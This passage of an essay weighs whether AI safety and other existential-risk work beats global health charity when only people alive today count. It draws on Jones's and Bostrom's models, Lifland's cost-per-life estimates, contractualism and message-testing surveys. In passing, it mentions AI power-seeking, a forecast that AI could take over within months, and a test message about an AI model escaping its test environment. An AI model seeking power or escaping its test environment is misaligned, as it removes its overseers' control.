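Actual spending is far lower. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025), a pseudonymous forum post written with AI assistance, converts Jones's results into $290 billion to $1.5 trillion a year. (The upper figure should be about $2.3 trillion if it represents 8% of GDP.) An "OOM" is a factor of ten, so the title implies that the world spends less than $290 million a year, or less than $1.5 billion if the comparison is with the top of the range. This is a rough guide at best, and any such total depends on how much of AI companies' own safety work it includes. Even so, a tenfold increase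 from $1.5 billion would cost only about 0.05% of US GDP, so governments could spend much more before they had to decide whether Jones's percentages are right.

### Counting the benefits of AI

Jones's spending paper assumes that companies will build advanced AI whatever happens. But people alive today could also gain from advanced AI, and a calculation based on their interests has to count those gains. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks when the gains justify continuing despite a risk of extinction. The answer depends on the curvature of utility, meaning how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

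A simplified version of the problem shows why. Suppose AI raises growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction in each year it runs, and a planner must decide when to switch it off. The planner should stop once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the 1% risk of losing everything then offsets the 10% gain in consumption. Say the ratio starts at six.

- With logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption is equally valuable however rich people already are. The planner runs the AI for 40 years. Consumption rises 55-fold, and the chance of extinction along the way is 33%.
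- With the stronger curvature that Jones uses in his spending model, the planner stops after four and a half years. Consumption is 57% higher and the chance of extinction is about 4%.

In the second case, utility has a ceiling. Even unlimited wealth would justify a one-off extinction risk of no more than 1 in 7.

Relatively large risks can be worth taking if AI also reduces mortality, a finding Jones called surprising. This is because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does. If people face a 1% risk of death each year and AI halves it, their life expectancy doubles, so a gamble on AI raises expected years of life as long as the extinction risk is below 50%. Discounting future years at 1% lowers that limit to 25%, which is well above the 1 in 7 risk that unlimited wealth would justify with the stronger curvature.

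This comparison assumes that the economy would stagnate without advanced AI. Tom Houlden (2024) extends Jones's paper and shows that the case for accepting high risks weakens if the economy can also grow without it.

### When would existing people want superintelligence?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2003 that very long delays to technology can be worthwhile for the sake of future generations if they reduce existential risk. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only people who already exist and reaches a very different result. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because about 170,000 people already die every day.

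His first model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if (1 − risk) × 1,400 is more than 40, where risk is the chance that it kills everyone. This is true for any risk below 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the risk would have to be below 33%.

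Bostrom then considers delaying the launch while safety research reduces the risk. A year's delay gives each person about a 2.5% chance of dying before the launch, so waiting is worthwhile only while safety work raises the chance of a successful launch by more than that. If research cuts the remaining risk by 10% a year, waiting stops being worthwhile once the risk has fallen to about 19%. The table shows how long people should wait at that rate of progress.

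| Assumptions | 5% initial risk | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Future years discounted at 3% | No wait | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Discounting, and life twice as good afterwards | No wait | No wait | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| The same, with extra years worth progressively less | No wait | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

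In the last row, someone who starts with a 50% risk and waits the recommended time still launches with a 21% chance of killing everyone.

Another of Bostrom's models lets the pace of safety work vary. He expects the fastest progress just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence, because researchers can then study the system itself. The best plan is often to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deployment, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The burst of progress is an assumption, and the plan fails if it doesn't happen or if developers deploy without pausing. Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire, such as driving research underground or becoming a permanent ban, and says that his models don't on their own support any particular policy.

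Critics objected mostly to what Bostrom left out. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit pointed out that existing people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives, since they also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours waiting but concern for ageing parents favours speed, and that he "would not argue that this is the correct stance" overall. Others noted that he ignores outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controls the AI.

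Another commenter asked why Bostrom treats medical progress without superintelligence as a side case. This matters a great deal, because almost all the harm from waiting comes from ordinary deaths. In one of his scenarios, where the technology is ready now and carries a 50% risk, the best pause is 1.3 years. If medicine had already cut death rates to the level he expects from superintelligence, the best pause would be 6.3 years with a 3% discount rate and 14.9 years with 1.5%.

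In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58, and thinks the race to superintelligence threatens his chance of reaching 65. Concern for present lives can therefore lead to a different conclusion from Bostrom's, depending on how large the risk is and how much a delay would reduce it.

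In 2022, MacAskill warned in a reply to the blogger Scott Alexander that people moved only by present interests may become accelerationists, who want AI to arrive sooner. Bostrom's models show how that could happen. Someone who gives great weight to future generations will accept delaying AI by decades for a modest cut in extinction risk, while someone who counts only the living must weigh that cut against the deaths of living people during the delay. Safety spending that doesn't delay AI avoids this conflict. The better life would be after AI, the more it is worth spending to survive its arrival.

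### What shorter timelines change

Forecasters now expect advanced AI much sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, all expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate by the research organisation METR that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. That estimate covers only one company, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that many people remain sceptical. He also reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months.

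These are mostly forecasts of what AI will be able to do, not of catastrophe, but they imply that the period of danger will come sooner. That strengthens the case based on present lives, because nearly everyone at risk in the next few years is already alive. Discounting also matters less. At the US government's 7% rate, a benefit loses half its value if it arrives in ten years, but only 13% if it arrives in two.

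However, short timelines leave fewer years for the money to work, so in Jones's model the best yearly share of GDP to spend rises from 10.2% when the danger is 20 years away to 16.9% when it is five years away. Those figures contain the error in his costs, and counting the cost of every year's spending reduces both to zero at a 1% risk. At a 10% risk, the corrected share still rises, from about 6% of GDP to about 28%. The model also assumes that safety research can absorb money at any speed, which is doubtful because researchers take years to train.

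Short timelines shift the emphasis of Bostrom's argument from speed to pausing. Accelerating development helps existing people only if the technology is still years away. In his scenario where it is already available and the risk is 20%, the best course is to wait 1.3 years before deploying it. Lifland and colleagues want to stop earlier, before companies build automated AI researchers that could set off rapid self-improvement, because they think companies are not on track to align them.

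## If only people alive today count, does this work beat global health charity?

A project can be an excellent use of public money but a poor use of a donation. A government can fund any project whose benefits exceed its costs, while a donor with a fixed sum has to consider what else the money could do. The usual comparison is with malaria nets and similar programmes, which GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, estimated in 2022 could save a life for about $4,500. That is roughly 1/1,500 of the $7 million per life that Shulman and Thornley used in their cautious case.

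### The claim that longtermism rarely matters

In *Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"* (2022), the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda argued that recruiters for effective altruism (EA), a movement to find the most effective ways of helping others, should stop opening with moral philosophy. He thinks either of two claims is enough to make their case: that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction in his lifetime, or that biological risks have at least a 0.1% chance. Nanda is vaguely sympathetic to person-affecting views and gives people alive now more weight than distant generations, but he thinks this makes almost no difference to what he should do.

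His own estimate for AI is 10–20%. Evolution produced human intelligence under tight constraints, so he expects that engineers can surpass it, and a very capable system with a badly specified goal could have reason to seek power. On biology, he points out that researchers have tried to make bird flu spread between people, and that some DNA synthesis companies wouldn't stop a customer from ordering smallpox.

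A 1% risk of AI killing all 8 billion people alive today amounts to 80 million expected deaths, but Nanda doesn't estimate what it would cost to reduce that risk. At GiveWell's price of $4,500 per life, saving 80 million people would cost $360 billion, if charities could absorb that much. To compete, removing a hundredth of the AI risk would therefore have to cost less than $3.6 billion, and removing a hundredth of a 0.1% biological risk less than $360 million.

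Two months later, Scott Alexander made a similar comparison in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* (2022). He valued a one-in-a-million chance of preventing an apocalypse at 7,000 lives, which GiveWell-style charities could save for about $30 million. He thought that spending $30 million on prevention could probably reduce the risk by much more than one in a million, and concluded that longtermism rarely changes practical decisions.

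Alexander had to invent a case in which longtermists and people who ignore future generations would disagree. The choice is between lifting 1 billion people out of poverty for certain and a 1% chance of stopping a war that would kill all 10 billion people on Earth. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, someone who ignores future generations is indifferent, while a longtermist would much prefer the chance to stop the war. Alexander doubts that anyone faces such a choice. Commenters suggested a more realistic disagreement, over shelters that would keep a few people alive through a catastrophe. These look much less valuable to someone who counts only people alive today, because for them a rise in the death toll from 99% to 100% is no worse than a rise from 80% to 81%.

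Alexander's *Book Review* (August 2022) of MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* returns to the question. It rejects the idea that creating happy people is good in itself, because that idea leads to what philosophers call the Repugnant Conclusion. The argument starts with 5 billion extremely happy people and adds another 5 billion who are slightly less happy, which harms nobody. The next step shares the happiness equally, at a level that raises the average. Repeating these steps eventually produces a trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, even though each step looked like an improvement. MacAskill doesn't think this is a decisive objection, but Alexander would rather refuse the first step.

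Alexander still supports work on existential risk, because he doesn't want to die along with everyone he knows. But he also relies on a common-sense principle that human extinction would be "extra bad". If the calculation already includes every living person's death, the extra badness must come from something else, such as the loss of humanity's future. So his argument doesn't depend only on harm to people alive today.

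### Lifland's estimates

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the AI timelines update discussed above, tested the claim in August 2022 by estimating the cost of saving the life of one person alive today. His estimates were $375 for AI safety, $1,000 for preventing biological catastrophes and $1,250 for preventing nuclear war, compared with $4,500 for global health. He put animal welfare at the equivalent of $450 per human life, a figure that depends heavily on how much weight one gives to animal suffering.

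Alexander points out in his review that AI safety still beats global health by a factor of 12. Lifland, however, treated estimates within a factor of 10 to 100 of each other as roughly equal because his inputs were so uncertain. He thought that strongly prioritizing existential risk might therefore require some concern for future people.

The AI estimate starts from an old guess by 80,000 Hours that another $100 million a year would reduce the risk by 1%. Lifland assumed that the spending would last 30 years and that "1%" meant a hundredth of a 10% risk, or 0.1 percentage points. On those assumptions, $3 billion would save an expected 8 million people alive today. If 80,000 Hours meant a full percentage point, each life would cost under $40.

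Lifland's estimate for biological risk is weaker still. A published estimate that $250 billion would remove a hundredth of a 3% risk implies a cost of $104,000 per life saved, 23 times the cost of saving a life through global health charity. Because that estimate was described as conservative, Lifland made it about 100 times more favourable. He knew of no estimate for nuclear war, so he used a cost figure from biological risk.

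Readers found further problems:

- **Diminishing returns.** One commenter guessed that donations made after the first billion dollars or so achieve 10 to 100 times less. If $375 describes the early money, later donations would save a life for between $3,750 and $37,500. Lifland replied that AI safety researchers had no settled methods yet, so it wasn't clear that anyone had already used up the easy gains.
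- **Population turnover.** Like Shulman's 2021 calculation, these estimates count people who are not yet born. The same correction leaves only 40% of the lives saved, which raises the cost for AI to about $940 and for biology to $2,500. It is much smaller for AI if the danger comes within a few years.
- **A threshold mistaken for an estimate.** Lifland also gave a range of $125 to $1,250 for existential risk work in general. He took it from a proposal that funders should be willing to pay $100 million to $1 billion for each 0.01 percentage points. Willingness to pay that price doesn't show that anyone can deliver the reduction for it.

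Age matters too, because malaria nets mostly save young children, while today's adults will have fewer years left by the time a catastrophe strikes. Under the same assumptions about turnover, and if each child saved lives 60 more years, global health charity costs about $75 per year of life saved. Lifland's figures imply about $35 for AI safety, which is still cheaper, and about $94 for biological work, which is now slightly more expensive.

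### One package, two verdicts

Thornley later said in an online discussion that the more optimistic calculation in his chapter with Shulman implies a cost of about $9,000 for each present life saved. The $400 billion package would save 0.5% of 9 billion people, or 45 million, at about $8,900 each. The same $9,000 would save about two lives if spent on malaria prevention, or reduce the suffering of 12.6 million shrimp. Thornley concluded that if future people don't matter, global health or animal welfare is the better cause.

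The package still easily passes the government's test. Even if the government counts only American lives and assumes a catastrophe kills no more than 5 billion people worldwide, it pays about $440,000 per life, far below $7 million. The results differ because a government doesn't normally ask whether its money would save more people abroad.

Another participant called Thornley's conclusion clearly wrong. The participant supposed that an effort as large as the Manhattan Project, which cost about $26 billion in today's money, would reduce existential risk by one percentage point. That would save 80 million people alive today in expectation, at $325 each. Thornley replied that every such calculation has to be "a little vibes-based", because there is little evidence on how much a given measure would reduce the risk.

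| Estimate | Spending | Cut in risk (percentage points) | Cost per present life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project-sized AI effort | $26bn | 1 | $325 |
| Lifland, AI | $3bn | 0.1 | $375 |
| Lifland, biology | $2.4bn | 0.03 | $1,000 |
| *GiveWell's global health charities* | | | *$4,500* |
| Shulman and Thornley, less cautious | $400bn | 0.5 | $8,900 |
| Shulman and Thornley, cautious | $400bn | 0.1 | $44,000 |
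| Biology, published estimate | $250bn | 0.03 | $104,000 |

These costs differ by a factor of about 300, almost entirely because they are based on different guesses about how much risk a dollar removes. Ord's objection to judging the package as a whole also applies to the $9,000, because a donor could fund only the AI work, at a cost of up to $10 billion. The AI work alone would match global health if it cut the risk by 0.025 percentage points, a twentieth of what Shulman and Thornley expect from the whole package. Donors who think the danger from AI is large and close have a reasonable case for preferring the AI work to global health charity, but the average cost of the package is not a reason to prefer it.

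The journalist Matt Yglesias, in *What's long-term about "longtermism"?* (2022), called the debate over priorities "a little bit fake". He argued that if a malaria researcher discovered a parasite likely to wipe out humanity within decades, the hard part would be convincing people it was real, and nobody would need a theory about future generations. He also argued that one person quickly runs out of useful things to do about AI risk. He thought repeating himself in every column wouldn't help, so he writes about AI occasionally and gives 10% of his subscription revenue to GiveWell's fund.

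Lifland accepted this for someone in Yglesias's position, but not for people choosing a career, who have to commit most of their working time to one problem. A researcher with unusual skills can also do more good by working on existential risk, even if their donations would do more good buying malaria nets.

### Do other moral views agree?

A different argument, meant to avoid the choice between present and future people, appeals to whatever a person already values. Gavin Leech's *Existential risk as common cause* (2018) begins with someone who thinks only art makes life worth living. Extinction would end all art, so this person has a reason to prevent it. The same reasoning works for friendship, knowledge, justice and more than a hundred other values on a list Leech borrows from the researcher Caspar Oesterheld.

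Leech acknowledges that this shows only that reducing the risk is good. For reducing the risk to be the most important thing to do, extinction must also be fairly likely, fairly soon, and preventable. He then lists the views that would allow someone to reject the argument.

| Moral view | Does the argument apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialists who give future lives reasonable weight | Yes | Extinction ends all future instances of what they value |
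| Person-affecting views | Probably, if the risk over 80 years is about 1% | People alive now would die |
| Kantians, Aristotelians and some religious believers | Mostly no | They aim to honour a value in their own conduct, not to produce as much of it as possible |
| Egoists, and people who put those close to them first | Mostly no | They recognise little or no duty to distant strangers |
| Antinatalists and absolute negative utilitarians | No | They think life is generally bad |
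| People most concerned with vast future suffering | Not necessarily | They think some futures are worse than extinction |
| Deep ecologists who want humanity gone | In part | They would still oppose the end of all life |
| Nihilists | No | They think there are no moral facts |
| People who reject expected value, or want only "enough" good | No | A small chance of a huge loss doesn't move them |

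Leech's entry for consequentialists depends on future lives, because his main claim is that nobody's lifetime of promoting art could outweigh all the art still to come. Only his remark about person-affecting views supports the case based on present people. His 1% figure is a guess and, like Nanda's, doesn't account for cost. In the comments on Leech's post, one reader cited a model by Gregory Lewis that puts the cost of saving a present life at $100,000, compared with $3,500 for malaria nets. Another cited an estimate of $3 to $1,000 for AI safety. A third noted that the list omits Epicureans, who think that death isn't bad for the person who dies and so should care more about improving lives than extending them.

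Lifland found it suspicious that people who count future generations equally and people who ignore them reach the same conclusion. Ignoring future generations removes most of the people a longtermist wants to protect, so it would be surprising if the ranking of causes never changed. Leech had the same doubt about his own argument. The two groups could still agree, especially if the danger is close, but that claim needs evidence about costs.

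Contractualism, which the philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed, goes further and rejects adding up small benefits across many people. On this view, an act is right if it can be justified to each person it affects. Bob Fischer and an anonymous co-author apply it to charity in Rethink Priorities' *If contractualism, then AMF*. AMF is the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets, and Rethink Priorities is a research organisation. Their argument has three steps:

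1. A grave harm to one person outweighs tiny harms to any number of others. In Scanlon's example, a technician is receiving painful electric shocks, and rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup broadcast for ten minutes. We should rescue him however many people are watching.
2. The same applies to risks. Suppose Amy has a 50% chance of dying within the hour and 200 other people each have a 1% chance. We should save Amy if we can't do both, although saving the others would prevent two deaths on average and saving her prevents half of one.
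3. Bed nets cut some people's risk of death by much more than a donation to existential risk work cuts anyone's. The people who need nets therefore have the stronger claim.

The third step depends on how much each kind of work reduces people's risk of death. Fischer and his co-author assume that work on existential risk might lower the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, and they concede that this work would be the better choice if the danger from AI were high enough and people could reduce it enough. One reader estimated that a bed net lowers an average recipient's risk of death by up to about 0.6 percentage points over the net's two-year life. Shulman and Thornley's less cautious package would lower everyone's risk by nearly as much, and some contractualists consider how many people benefit when individual claims are almost equal. The objection is therefore much stronger against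 a single donation than against a large government programme.

### Which argument should advocates use?

Alexander and Nanda also thought that "you and everyone you know might die" would persuade more people than an argument about the year 30,000. In a long comment replying to Alexander, MacAskill accepted that the world should do far more about global catastrophic risk even if everyone cared only about the next 20 years. But he preferred to promote longtermism, because people should advertise their goals and not just the means they currently favour. People urged to eat less meat for their health may switch from beef to chicken, which harms more animals. Similarly, people who join only because they fear AI may lose interest if progress slows.

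MacAskill also doubted that appeals to fear work better. He cited early message tests by Rethink Priorities in which the educated public reacted similarly to longtermism and existential risk. Of the three best messages, one called for preparing for pandemics and other threats, one warned that people's children or grandchildren could well face a disaster, and one appealed to the good of later generations. A commenter objected that the first two are mainly about risk.

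Later experiments favoured Alexander on the label. Rethink Priorities' *Testing Framings of EA and Longtermism* (2024) reports three surveys:

- About 1,400 American adults rated eight causes, each in a randomly chosen moderate or controversial wording. For AI, the moderate version mentioned safety through research and regulation, and the other mentioned human extinction. People generally liked the controversial wordings less, but for pandemics the wording made little difference.
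- About 2,100 American adults saw either the names of several ideas, their descriptions, or both. Longtermism did badly in all three groups, while "global catastrophic risk reduction" did fairly well.
- About 1,200 British adults rated named and described ideas on a seven-point scale. AI safety averaged 6.00, global catastrophic risk reduction 5.95, effective giving 5.65 and longtermism 4.75. The researchers estimate that about 78% of people would rate AI safety above longtermism.

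Longtermism still scored above the midpoint of the British scale, so people liked it less but didn't reject it. The descriptions may explain part of the gap. The one for longtermism was abstract and mentioned effects "hundreds or thousands of years away", while the one for catastrophic risk named pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities describes the studies as pilots, and they mostly measured how much people liked the ideas, which doesn't show whether anyone would donate or change career. Prediction markets were wrong about four of the six results they covered, which supports MacAskill's warning that it is hard to guess which messages will work.

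The evidence is less favourable to opening with extinction. In an earlier survey, 59% of respondents agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority and 26% disagreed, according to Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*. The most common objection was that other problems matter more. But people may agree with a statement without acting on it. Emslie (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective AI theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. American focus groups in Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) responded well to a message that began with current harms, moved on to an AI model that escaped its test environment, and then raised catastrophe. This was a small test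 by a consultancy, but it suggests that extinction can work at the end of an argument.

Lifland thought that if the case based on present lives might not beat global health charity, it was somewhat misleading to tell potential recruits that future generations make no difference, especially when asking them to commit their careers. He suggested that advocates first introduce the risks and explain that many could arrive soon, then say openly that the chance of a long future is part of why they give this work such high priority.
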